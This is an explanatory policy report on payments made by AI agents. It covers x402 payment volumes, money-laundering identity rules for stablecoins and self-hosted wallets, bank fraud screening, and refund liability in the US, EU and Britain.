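Several companies have also counted x402 payments, and their totals differ widely. Levine, a partner at the investment firm a16z crypto, compared three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million according to x402's own website, about $3 million in one company's blockchain data, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed apparent fake trades. Visa counted $15.0 million from x402's launch to April 21, 2026, excluding payments it identified as fake or tests. A newer rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, handled about $25,000 in its first weeks.

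Hodge found $52.7 million in payments on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains between May 2025 and early September 2026. He then removed wallets that paid themselves, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, about half the total. Ling and colleagues used a different method, and their upper figure is also a little under half of their total.

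Hodge then estimated how much of the remainder came from AI agents, since any programmer can write a simple script that pays through x402. His looser test counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. They accounted for 7.5% of the remainder, or roughly $1.9 million. His stricter test also required months of activity, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers who met it accounted for 0.6%, or roughly $150,000. Hodge concedes that he may have missed agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price.

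Bitquery reached a far larger total, $2.59 billion in August 2026, because it counted every signed authorisation on five blockchains, whoever submitted it. Almost nine tenths of that money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Bitquery's headline estimate of agents' payments on Base and Polygon is about $57,000 for the month. Its own details suggest that this is too low, because a single loop of one-cent payments on Polygon accounts for the whole sum, and one wallet on Base spent roughly another $90,000 over 52 days. The corrected amount would still be a tiny fraction of the $2.59 billion.

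Card networks have not seen much agent spending either, although Hobart-Williams reported that purchases between businesses looked more promising.

### What the totals leave out

Counts of x402 payments can overstate or understate how much money bypasses checks. They include some payments from wallets held by a company that may have identified the principal. An agent can also send stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet without using x402. That transfer looks like any other transfer between two people, and counts based on signed authorisations or facilitators would not include it.

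Nobody has a reliable total for those transfers. FATF earlier tried to measure stablecoin and other crypto transfers that involve no regulated firm, but could not give definitive figures because the data from different companies disagreed too much. In March 2026 it still described the task as challenging. Companies that analyse blockchains classify addresses differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Agents' transfers could also be hidden among a very large number of others. According to FATF, all stablecoins together were worth $316 billion in October 2025, with $156 billion traded in 24 hours. The $44.1 million that Ling and colleagues counted over 280 days is less than a thousandth of that day's trading.

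The evidence indicates only that agents currently spend little on purchases through x402, at most about $20 million on Base over roughly nine months and possibly far less. The amount they send by plain transfer is unknown.

### How fast it could grow

The number of payments has swung too widely to show a trend. Cryptopolitan (2026) reported 8.7 million x402 transfers in the week of August 17, up from under a million a week in March but below the record of 20.1 million in a week of November 2025. Ling and colleagues found that the November surge on Base came from fewer wallets making more payments each, as the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 118,764. The largest lasting drop began on January 1, 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging a fee for each payment. Some large operators also wound down their wallets that month, so the fee may not explain the whole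 drop. But people who needed what they were buying would probably not have stopped because of a small fee.

More recent signs of growth are also ambiguous. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports findings from Chainalysis, another blockchain-tracing company. In late 2025, the median new wallet waited 73 days after its first deposit before paying for anything, but by the third quarter of 2026 the wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of active wallets received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Chainalysis's head of research expects exponential growth, because activity attracts more activity. These figures could come from developers who have come to rely on agents that make payments, or from an operator who funds many wallets to inflate a count.

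Bitquery's data on sellers are more informative because they separate casual sellers from busy ones. Fewer than 6% of the sellers on Base that took a payment in July 2026 took another in August. But about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers that received ten or more payments in July were still trading in August. This suggests there is a small group of lasting businesses from which real growth could start.

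If demand arrives, little in the technology would slow the growth in payments. Opening a wallet requires no application or approval, and the network has already carried 20 million payments in a week. Large companies are preparing for more. The foundation that oversees x402 started in July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

Agents' spending could grow without an equal growth in payments that bypass banks. Visa expects agents to use cards for ordinary consumer purchases and stablecoins for tiny payments between programs. Card purchases could grow quickly too, because Visa's network already has 5.2 billion cards and other payment credentials in use, according to PYMNTS. If spending divides as Visa expects, the payments that skip a bank could become very numerous while the money involved stays modest. But x402's signed authorisations also work for large sums, and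 an agent with enough money in its wallet could sign a payment of $10 million as easily as one for a cent. The contract that dominates Bitquery's total began operating on the blockchain Arbitrum in May 2026 and took in about $2.3 billion in August, including one payment of $10 million.

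## Identity checks and the search for laundered money

A bank told to pay out $10 million knows whose money it is, can compare the payment with the customer's earlier ones and may have to report it to the government. If an AI agent signs the same payment from a self-hosted wallet, there may be no one to make these checks or file a report. Regulators enforcing anti-money-laundering law have faced a version of this problem since bitcoin appeared, and their record shows how far they have managed to restore the missing checks.

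### What a bank collects, watches and reports

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires a bank to verify the identity of anyone opening an account, as far as is reasonable and practicable. The bank must also keep a record of the information it used and compare the name with government lists of suspected terrorists. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal from FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crime bureau) and four banking regulators, would apply much the same requirements to companies that issue stablecoins. A firm would have to collect an individual's name, date of birth, street address (not a post office box) and identification number. The number would be a taxpayer number for an American and could be a passport number for a foreigner. The firm would then need procedures, suited to its own risks, for forming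 a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is.

After that, the bank monitors the account for payments that don't fit what it knows about the customer's job and the account's purpose. If a nurse's salary account receives forty transfers from strangers in a week and is empty by the end of it, the bank's software should raise an alert, and an employee should investigate. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a collection for a colleague's leaving present. If the bank still suspects that transactions of $5,000 or more involve the proceeds of crime, or can find no reasonable explanation for them, US rules require it to file a suspicious activity report. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts that prompted the report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

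Each step depends on an account. Notabene, which sells compliance software to crypto firms, explains in its *Response to the Joint Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that an identity check works only if the firm can withhold something the person wants until they prove who they are. Monitoring needs the account's history to compare new activity against. An investigator who receives a report needs a name, which the bank has because it asked for one when the account was opened.

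A case from India in FATF's March 2026 report shows how much of the evidence comes from customers' exchange accounts. A crypto exchange noticed a group of customers who only received the stablecoin USDT, sold it at once and withdrew the rupees to a bank. Their internet addresses pointed to Southeast Asia, and several had logged in from the same device. The exchange could not reach them on the phone numbers on file, but it reached 21 of them through a messaging service. India's financial intelligence unit, which receives reports of suspicious transactions, concluded that Indians working in scam centres were sending their wages home this way. It placed 241 user locations in and around scam compounds in Cambodia. The blockchain alone would have shown only USDT moving between addresses, without names, phone numbers or devices.

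### Bitcoin and the search for a firm to regulate

Bitcoin, launched in 2009, let people hold and send money without an account at any firm, so no firm was in a position to run the checks a bank runs on its customers. Regulators turned to the exchanges, where people traded bitcoin for ordinary money. In March 2013, FinCEN issued guidance that treated a business as a money transmitter, the legal category for firms such as Western Union, if it exchanged virtual currency or accepted it from one person and sent it to another. The category does not include people who only spend bitcoin on goods or services.

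A money transmitter has lighter duties than a bank. FinCEN says it needs procedures for verifying customers but not a full customer identification programme. For transfers above $3,000, it must collect identifying information and sometimes verify it. In 2019 FATF extended this approach internationally through its standards, which say countries should license or register exchanges and custodians and supervise them. Under the travel rule, exchanges must also pass on the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer, as banks do with a wire.

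Some exchanges ignored these duties for years. Binance, the largest, let customers trade with only an email address as identification until August 2021. In 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges over its failures and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Binance was still the largest exchange after it began requiring identity documents from everyone. This is only a rough measure of how many customers will accept an identity check, because a ranking by trading volume does not show how many left, and Binance also dropped some trading fees in 2022. But Binance's continued lead fits Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper must control something its customers cannot easily get elsewhere. Traders wanted Binance's prices and its large pool of buyers and sellers, which a self-hosted wallet does not provide.

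Someone who only wants to make payments needs an exchange much less. They may use one to buy the tokens and perhaps another to sell them, but they can make the payments in between without any firm. In December 2020, FinCEN proposed monitoring some of this activity through banks and exchanges. They would have had to report transfers of more than $10,000 between their customers and self-hosted wallets, and record the other party's name and address for transfers of more than $3,000. The investment firm a16z (2021), which backs crypto companies, objected that FinCEN had announced the rule late on the Friday before Christmas and given the public six business days to comment on what was arguably the most significant rule it had ever proposed for the industry.

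FinCEN had still not adopted that rule when it returned to the subject in 2026. It also dropped a separate plan from about the same time. According to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, that plan would have greatly lowered the size of cross-border transfer at which firms must collect identifying information, and applied the requirement to cryptocurrency.

Regulators restored identification at the points where people change money into crypto and back, but not for transfers between self-hosted wallets. Getting the largest exchange to comply took most of a decade.

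### No one to file the report

This gap matters more if criminals can avoid exchanging their crypto for dollars. For a long time they eventually had to make that exchange, because few sellers accepted crypto and launderers wanted dollars. Stablecoins reduce that need, since sellers can hold them without worrying that their price will halve.

No firm is obliged to report suspicious transfers between self-hosted wallets, which FATF's March 2026 report calls a structural limitation of the rules. When a customer sends tokens from an exchange to a self-hosted wallet, the exchange should collect details of both parties to that first transfer. If the tokens then pass through five more wallets, the exchange may see the movements on the blockchain without knowing who is making them. The company that issued the tokens can sometimes freeze them, but it does not know who holds them either.

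Holders can also convert stablecoins to dollars without going through the issuer or a licensed exchange. FATF describes informal brokers and peer-to-peer platforms that swap stablecoins for cash or bank money without a licence, and calls this a critical loophole. Some users don't need to convert their stablecoins. North Korean organisations, for example, have used USDT in sales of military equipment and of raw materials such as copper for munitions.

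A Canadian case in the same report shows that investigators can still partly succeed. A network suspected of drug trafficking bought the cryptocurrency ether at a regulated exchange, swapped it for stablecoins on services that did not identify anyone, and moved the stablecoins through a shell company's wallets. It cashed out partly through informal brokers and partly through regulated exchanges. Information from Canada's financial intelligence unit let the police trace the proceeds and identify the network. The regulated exchanges' identity checks, together with the public ledger, partly made up for the lack of checks on the services used in between. Investigators would have had much less information if the network had used informal brokers both to buy the cryptocurrency and to cash out.

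This evidence doesn't establish how common such laundering is, since the FATF report draws on 29 case studies that governments chose to submit. The report also cites a Chainalysis estimate that stablecoins made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025, but that estimate covers transfers through exchanges as well as between self-hosted wallets. FATF concludes that a significant proportion of illicit stablecoin transactions involve self-hosted wallets but gives no figure, and it describes the data on ordinary purchases with stablecoins as limited.

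Countries have mostly responded by tightening controls at the point where tokens leave a regulated firm. Some exchanges cap what a customer may send to a self-hosted wallet. Singapore expects exchanges to consider measures such as allowing transfers only to wallets that customers own, and verifying that ownership. If a principal funded an agent's wallet from an exchange, rules like these would let the exchange link the principal to that wallet, but they would not reveal whom the agent went on to pay.

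### The US proposal for stablecoin issuers

The company that issues a token could also check identities, since every token starts there. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect on January 18, 2027, makes approved stablecoin issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. It also requires them to identify and verify their account holders. In June 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators proposed rules for these checks. FinCEN estimates that the rules would at first apply to about 50 issuers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

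The proposal divides stablecoin activity into a primary and a secondary market. The primary market covers dealings with the issuer, such as buying new tokens, redeeming them for dollars or leaving them in the issuer's custody. The secondary market covers everything else. FinCEN's examples include buying stablecoins on an exchange and paying a shop from a self-hosted wallet, as an agent would when buying headphones through x402.

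Issuers would have to identify their customers only in the primary market. An "account" would mean a formal relationship with the issuer. Owning the issuer's tokens would not create one, and neither would a transfer in which the issuer takes part only through its smart contract, the program that records who holds the tokens. Most issuers deal directly with only a few large firms, mainly exchanges, so nearly all users would fall outside the rule.

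FinCEN and the regulators gave several reasons for stopping there. The GENIUS Act refers to account holders "with" the issuer, and existing rules for banks and brokers also depend on a formal relationship. A smart contract does not collect names or documents, so the issuer has nothing to verify. If every transfer created a customer, an issuer would have to identify users all over the world. In the proposal, the agencies called such a duty "nearly impossible" for issuers to carry out and warned that it could "potentially cripple the industry".

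The claim that identification in the secondary market is nearly impossible holds for tokens that anyone may receive, such as the large dollar stablecoins. But an issuer can restrict who receives a token. FATF describes a Swiss financial institution that plans to issue a franc stablecoin through a subsidiary. Its smart contract will reject any transfer unless both wallets are on an approved list, and a bank or exchange will have to verify the owner of a self-hosted wallet before the wallet can be added. Identification is therefore technically possible, but a token that only approved wallets can hold is less useful as money and would compete with unrestricted ones. The American choice is therefore a judgement about cost and competition as much as about technology.

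The proposal may cover an outsider in one case, when someone who bought tokens on an exchange redeems them with the issuer. FinCEN thinks this could open an account and make the person a customer, and asked whether the rule should be clearer about it. The Crypto Council for Innovation (2026), an industry group, also wanted clarification of these one-time redemptions, and Notabene recommended that the rule state that they open an account. Redemption would then restore the identity check at the end of the chain for honest holders. But the people investigators most want to identify can sell to an informal broker instead, as FATF found, so the duty would be weakest against them.

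### Barr's objection and the comments

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, voted for the proposal. In *Statement on the Proposal for Customer Identification Program Requirements* (2026), he supported requirements similar to those for banks but thought that the rules under the GENIUS Act did not yet do enough about crime in the secondary market. Some exchanges have duties in their home countries, he wrote, but it is "far too easy for bad actors to evade these restrictions". He promised to read closely the public's answers on whether any part of the identification duty should extend to the secondary market. This was one of eight questions the agencies put to the public, according to Latham & Watkins' *Banking Regulators Propose Customer Identification Rules Under the GENIUS Act* (2026).

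Notabene answered no, arguing that the GENIUS Act does not authorise so wide a duty. It also argues that an issuer that takes no part in a transfer has nothing to withhold from the people who do, so such a duty "produces paperwork rather than identification". Notabene adds that hundreds of millions of people may hold a stablecoin, while hundreds of thousands deal with an issuer, and predicts that a wider duty would push activity towards issuers outside US supervision.

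Notabene would rather rely on the exchanges and custodians that hold wallets for customers. These firms already know their customers and can share names with each other before a transfer settles. Firms in Notabene's network have blocked more than $757 million in transfers because the recipient's details did not match. Notabene sells the software for sharing this information, so it benefits if regulators agree. Its argument is persuasive for transfers between two such firms, where a mismatch can stop a payment that nobody could reverse later. The argument is much weaker for transfers between two self-hosted wallets, which Barr's concern is partly about, because neither side has a firm to compare the names.

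In *Comment Letter on Proposed Rule*, Jackson (2026), a Harvard law professor, accepts the agencies' line for now but worries about how long it will last. He asks the agencies to state that they based it on the technology now available, so that they can move it later. He also wants issuers to be free to try out identity checks in the secondary market without creating a legal duty for themselves or facing penalties merely because a reasonable experiment failed to catch every criminal. Issuers that fear punishment for imperfect checks may decide not to run any.

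Regulators are also considering rules for the exchanges themselves. After comments closed in August, PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) reported that regulators wanted the identification rules to explicitly cover secondary-market firms that have customers. Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026) reported that the Treasury had proposed a few days earlier to extend liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges. A companion proposal from April, on issuers' wider duties against money laundering, drew nearly ninety comments. Covington's *GENIUS Act AML/CFT Update* (2026) found a range of views on how those duties should apply when the issuer is not a party to the transfer.

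The identification rule does not appear to have become final by early December 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, published its main stablecoin rule in October, but *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) notes that this rule left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking. Troutman Pepper Locke expected the final identification rule in 2027, with issuers having 12 months to comply. The new checks would then start in 2028, but they would not cover an agent that pays from a self-hosted wallet.

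### Who the customer is when an agent holds the keys

An AI agent cannot be the customer, because FinCEN's regulations require a customer to be a "person", meaning an individual, a company or another entity with legal personality, which software lacks. The June proposal would also require a firm to identify an individual who opens an account for someone who cannot be a customer, such as a child, or for a club that is not a legal person. Whether or not a court would compare an agent to such a club, the firm would have to look for the human or company behind the agent.

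That helps only if there is an account to open. If there isn't, whether the agent's operator has duties of its own under existing US rules depends largely on who controls the money.

| Who controls the wallet | Likely position of the operator | Who may know the principal |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, who runs the agent on their own computer | A user, with no duty to identify anyone | The exchange that sold the tokens |
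| A company that holds and sends tokens for its customers | A money transmitter | The company |
| A company that pays with its own tokens and bills its customers | Probably a user or an ordinary seller | The company and its customers' banks or card issuers |
| A company and the principal, who must both approve a transfer | Probably a software supplier, unless the company can move the money alone | Perhaps only the exchange that sold the tokens |

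The second row is the clearest case. A company that accepts stablecoins from customers and sends them wherever its agents decide is doing what the 2013 guidance describes, even though an AI model does the job instead of a clerk. It must have an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions, but may not realise this if it thinks of itself as a software business.

In the third row, a research service might buy web pages for one cent each from its own wallet and charge its customers a monthly subscription. Because it spends its own money, it probably isn't transmitting money for anyone else. Even a company that does handle customers' money may fall outside the category if it does so only as an integral part of selling them another service. A shopping agent's operator could try to rely on that exemption, and the outcome would depend on whether moving the money was the service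 itself or only incidental to it.

The last row is difficult because companies increasingly build wallets in which no single party can move the money. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, whether such a company is a money transmitter depends on who owns the tokens, where they are stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network and whether the company has total independent control over the money. A company that supplies only the second of two keys is generally not a money transmitter. Notabene cites the same guidance to argue that suppliers of software or communications tools are not money transmitters either, as long as they do not accept and transmit money themselves.

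This test was written for wallets that wait for a person's instructions, but an agent chooses the recipient, amount and timing itself. Suppose a principal signs a broad permission in advance and the operator's software makes every later decision. The principal still owns the tokens and can withdraw the permission, so the operator lacks total independent control, even though in practice it decides where the money goes. The June proposal's definition of a digital asset service provider might also leave out such an operator, because it excludes anyone who develops or operates a "self-custodial" software interface, meaning one through which users control their own tokens. A regulator could reply that this exclusion doesn't cover an agent, because an agent makes choices for the user instead of only carrying them out.

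FATF's standards exempt companies that only supply self-hosted wallets, but a wallet business that actively facilitates transfers for other people should be regulated like an exchange. An operator whose agent arranges and triggers payments arguably facilitates transfers. The standards do not bind companies directly, and each country decides how to write them into its own law.

Even where an operator is clearly a money transmitter, the rules are poorly suited to agents' payments. The duty to collect identifying information applies only to transfers above $3,000, and a typical x402 payment is a few cents. The operator would have to rely on its general know-your-customer procedures and on monitoring, but the usual warning signs do not work well for software. One sign on FATF's list is payments from many apparently unrelated people to one address, which a popular seller of data to agents would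 receive every day. Another is activity from internet addresses that the customer does not normally use, which an agent running in a distant data centre would produce. A monitoring team that followed up every such alert would spend its time on honest customers, but switching the alerts off for agents would give criminals a reason to use agents.

Banks will have the same difficulty when customers' agents pay from ordinary accounts. The identity check still works because the bank knows who the customer is, but once software takes over the spending, the account's history no longer shows what is normal for its owner.

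### The case for leaving some transfers unidentified

People buy newspapers and bus tickets with cash, and sellers aren't expected to check their identity. Defenders of self-hosted wallets want something similar online. They also argue that a public blockchain, unlike cash, keeps a permanent record of every payment, so anyone who links a name to an address can read its whole history. An agent's payments could be especially revealing, because the pages it buys may show what its principal is worried about, such as an illness or a divorce.

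Collecting identity records can also put customers at risk. Coin Center (2026), a group that advocates for cryptocurrency users, told FinCEN that a firm can create serious risks by collecting too much information as well as too little. It called current practice badly outdated because Americans still have to send firms images of their driving licences. In May 2025, Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy customers' data, including images of identity documents. Customers of a crypto exchange have particular reason to fear such thefts, because a thief who knows their names and balances can try to steal tokens that no bank will refund.

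Supporters of identity checks reply that a wallet gives a thief or a sanctions evader the same privacy it gives a reader of medical articles, and that this harms their victims. Barr's statement reflects this view. The argument is strongest for large sums, and the law already takes account of size, because the $3,000 threshold leaves most everyday transfers through money transmitters without a separate identity check. An agent that buys web pages for a cent each poses little risk of laundering. Much of the disagreement is therefore about large transfers, where privacy matters no less but the possible harm is much greater.

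Digital credentials might narrow the disagreement further, and Jackson suggests that issuers experiment with them. A person would prove their identity once to a trusted firm, which would issue a credential to their wallet. The wallet could then prove to a seller that its owner had passed the check and was not under sanctions, without revealing the owner's name. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without disclosing the facts behind it. An agent could present such a proof as easily as a person could. But the trusted firm would still hold the identity documents, so the method protects people from sellers and onlookers more than from a data breach. FATF acknowledges that a token open only to approved wallets may drive away users who do not want to be identified for privacy reasons.

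A simpler compromise would let unidentified wallets make small payments and require identification above a limit. FATF's rules already permit such limits for accounts without full identity checks. But with self-hosted wallets, a limit applies to an address, and one person can open any number of addresses. The operator lnpay, whose payments Ling and colleagues traced, had 337 wallets that each started with $40 or $50, so each would have looked like a small user. Limiting a person's total spending requires knowing which wallets belong to the same person, and that takes at least some of the identification the limit was meant to avoid. A credential could perhaps carry a single allowance for all of its owner's wallets without revealing the owner's name, but the June proposal would not require any issuer to accept such a credential.

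## Fraud screening and the right to a refund

Even after a bank has identified its customer, it has to decide whether the customer sent each payment and whether someone tricked them into sending it. The bank uses fraud screening to try to catch both problems before the money leaves the account. When screening fails, refund rules determine who loses the money.

### How a bank scores a payment

Suppose a customer sends $900 to an account they have never paid before. The bank's software checks which device they are using, where it is, how they type, and whether the amount and time fit their habits. It also checks other customers' payments, and the transfer is more suspicious if forty of them paid the same account for the first time this morning. A statistical model turns these signals into a score. The bank releases a payment with a low score, may ask for a one-time code if the score is higher,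 and holds or refuses the riskiest payments.

A fraud signal is useful only if it is more common in fraudulent payments than in genuine ones. As an invented example, suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and an unfamiliar device appears in 60% of fraudulent payments but only 2% of genuine ones. About 1 in 330 payments from unfamiliar devices would then be fraudulent. Now suppose agents make a tenth of the genuine payments, each from a device the bank doesn't recognise. Unfamiliar devices would then appear in 11.8% of genuine payments, and only about 1 in 2,000 payments from such devices would be fraudulent. A bank that kept stopping these payments would stop nearly six times as many genuine ones for each fraud it caught.

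Agents do not affect every signal equally.

| Signal | What it normally tells the bank | When an agent signs in from its operator's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Whether the customer has used it before | Shows a computer that may serve thousands of customers |
| Location | Whether the customer is likely to be there | Shows a data centre |
| Typing and pointer movements | Whether the usual person is at the keyboard | Missing, or similar to an attacker's program |
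| Hesitation, or a phone call during the payment | Whether a fraudster may be coaching the customer | Missing |
| Amount, time and frequency | Whether the payment fits the customer's habits | Still available, but the agent may have different habits |
| The recipient's history with other customers | Whether others have reported the account | Still available |

The first three signals tend to change together, so a model that treats them as separate warnings counts one harmless fact three times. If the agent runs on the customer's own computer, the device and location look normal, and the bank may notice nothing even when a fraudster has deceived the agent.

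Agents can also change payment patterns. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, imagines an assistant that checks an account every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. Such constant transfers can confuse systems that look for departures from human habits. Faquir and Werle (2025) write in *Agentic Commerce* that an agent may instead keep its transactions within limits that resemble ordinary shopping, so the usual warning signs never appear.

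When customers share their passwords with agents, banks typically flag and block the transactions, according to an industry source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Mills reported that agents had also contacted banks' call centres. Some banks are preparing "day after" plans to quickly secure accounts and restore customers' access after a serious incident. These reports come from unnamed insiders, and neither shows how often banks mistake honest agents for thieves or thieves for honest agents.

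### When apps signed in with customers' passwords

Banks had a similar problem with budgeting apps. From about 1999, companies called aggregators asked customers for their bank passwords, signed in as them and copied their balances and transactions from the screen. The industry calls this screen scraping. The bank's records showed a customer logging in when the login came from an aggregator's server, and thousands of logins from a few servers looked much like an attack with stolen passwords. An app that only needed to read a balance often held a password that could also be used to move money.

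In 2015, several large US banks temporarily cut off some aggregators, and customers' apps stopped updating. Banks and aggregators later built connections that let customers approve an app without giving it a password. But screen scraping continued where these connections were missing or unreliable. In Mondaq's *CFPB invites comments on new Section 1033 open banking rule*, the head of the American Bankers Association still calls it a "dangerous practice".

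Europe licensed the newcomers. In Germany, a company called Sofort let people pay online shops by entering their bank login details on its page, although the banks' terms forbade customers to share those details. In 2016, the German competition authority found that those terms unlawfully restricted competition. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in January 2018, required banks to give account access to two kinds of regulated firm, those that read account data and those that start payments at the customer's request.

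Firms that start payments must identify themselves to the bank, so it knows which company is acting. If an unauthorised payment goes through one of these firms, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. The firms must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. These rules gave banks back the information they needed for screening and moved some of the liability to the firms.

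PSD2 also requires customers to confirm most electronic payments with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that the fraud rate for card payments was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where this requirement may not apply. The difference suggests that the extra proof helps, but cross-border payments may be riskier anyway, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of licensing. A person has to supply the proof unless an exemption applies, so the system is poorly suited to agents that pay on their own.

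The United States took much longer. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the rule implementing it until October 2024. Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains that banks with at least $850 million in assets would have to share account information, including 24 months of transactions, free of charge with companies the customer authorised. The shared data would include the account details another company needs to collect a bank payment. Unlike PSD2, however, the rule created no general right to start payments through the bank's own systems.

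Banks challenged the rule in court, and in 2025 the CFPB first planned to abandon it. JPMorgan then told aggregators that it would charge them for data, partly because of fraud. According to an internal JPMorgan memo that CNBC reported on in July 2025, bank payments started through aggregators led to about $50 million in fraud claims and were 69% more likely than other payments to lead to a claim. In the same memo, JPMorgan reported that customers had prompted only 13% of the 1.89 billion data requests that aggregators made in June.

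Plaid, the largest aggregator, replied that customers authorise the access and that apps need data while the customer is away, for example to warn of an overdraft or suspicious activity. This addresses the complaint about unprompted requests better than the one about fraud. But the 69% figure does not show that aggregators cause fraud. People often use aggregators to fund new accounts at other companies, and so do thieves, so a fair comparison would match payments by size and type of recipient. JPMorgan also had a commercial reason to stress the costs, and in September 2025 it reached an agreement with Plaid that included fees.

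That summer, the CFPB decided to revise the rule substantially "in light of recent events in the marketplace", according to Larson's *Reversing course, CFPB says it will issue revised open banking rule*. In its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB reopened questions about fees, security, privacy and who may act as a consumer's "representative". A federal court froze the compliance deadlines that year, according to the Southwest Public Policy Institute, which opposes the 2024 rule.

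In August 2026, the CFPB sent a new open banking proposal to the White House for review but had not yet published the text, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB had considered letting banks charge for data after a certain number of free requests. Experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees, according to Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026).

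If "representative" excludes the companies that run AI agents, those companies will need each bank's consent to connect. Fees per request would be expensive for agents that check balances many times a day. Either result could push some customers back to sharing their passwords.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

A US consumer's right to a refund for a bank transfer depends mainly on whether they authorised it. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer is unauthorised if someone without actual authority made it and the consumer received no benefit, as *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors* summarises. The bank must investigate and refund such transfers, except for a limited share the customer may have to cover. That share is at most $50 if the customer reports a lost card or stolen code within two business days of discovering the loss, but it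 can grow if they wait.

If a fraudster tricks someone into revealing a password and then empties their account, the transfer is unauthorised and the bank must usually refund it. Oddly, the victim usually has no legal right to a refund if the fraudster persuades them to send the money themselves, because that counts as an authorised payment.

Giving a password to an agent is different again, because the customer does it willingly. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, a customer who gives a card or code to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person exceeds their instructions, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the same principle applies to AI agents, so the law presumes that a transfer was authorised even if the agent did something the customer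 never intended. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* notes that a third party may notify the bank on the customer's behalf. But someone first has to notice the problem, and an agent can make many payments before the customer checks.

Lande (2026) disagrees about banks' liability, warning in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase it. The commentary supports Goodwin's view when the customer chose the agent and the agent made a mistake. Lande's concern is more plausible if a criminal takes over the agent, because the customer never gave the criminal permission. The courts may have to decide, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that financial lawyers expected the growing use of agents to lead to litigation.

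US credit card customers also have the right to dispute a charge they authorised if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. The card issuer credits the customer and uses a chargeback to take the money back from the seller's bank, which then recovers it from the seller if it can. Debit card customers have no equivalent legal right for undelivered goods, but card networks' own rules often let them claim a refund.

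For online purchases, the networks usually put the cost of unauthorised payments on the seller's side too. Quick and colleagues note that this gives sellers a reason to block agents. Some of their interviewees wanted to remove that liability from sellers, as long as shopping-agent companies told customers that their rights were reduced. Goodwin adds that a customer who dislikes what an agent bought has an incentive to claim there was a delivery problem. Sellers with too many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their payment processor.

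### Britain's duty to refund people tricked into paying

Since October 7, 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers whom a fraudster deceives into making a domestic bank transfer. They normally have five business days to do so and may deduct up to £100. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but not if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The firm that received the transfer pays half the refund, which gives it a reason to close accounts that collect money from scams.

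Victims recovered a larger share of their losses under the rule. In its first nine months, firms refunded 88% of the money lost in claims it covered, or about £112 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In 2023, when refunds depended largely on a voluntary code, firms refunded 67%. The two figures do not cover exactly the same claims, so the actual gain may be somewhat smaller or larger.

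The effect on the amount of fraud is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 20% fewer such scams in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell by only 2%, to £450.7 million. The rule applied for less than three months of 2024. In the first half of 2025, cases fell 8% from a year earlier, while losses rose 12%. Firms may have stopped many small scams while criminals concentrated on larger ones, but these totals don't show how much of either change the rule caused.

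The rule covers neither international payments nor transfers of stablecoins. If a customer moves money to their own account at a crypto exchange and then sends tokens to a fraudster, the rule does not cover the loss, because the bank transfer reached the intended person. Fraudsters therefore have a reason to steer victims towards crypto.

### A fake shop and an agent that overspends

An agent told to buy headphones for no more than $200 might pay $200 to a fake shop that delivers nothing, or it might buy a $450 pair from an honest shop that delivers them. The table shows who would probably bear the loss in each case, before any claim against the agent's operator.

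| Means of payment | Fake shop | Agent that exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | The seller's bank, if the shop has disappeared | Usually the principal, or the seller if a dispute succeeds |
| US bank transfer | The principal | The principal |
| British bank transfer | The sending and receiving firms, if the rule applies | The principal, unless the payment counts as unauthorised |
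| Stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet | The principal | The principal |

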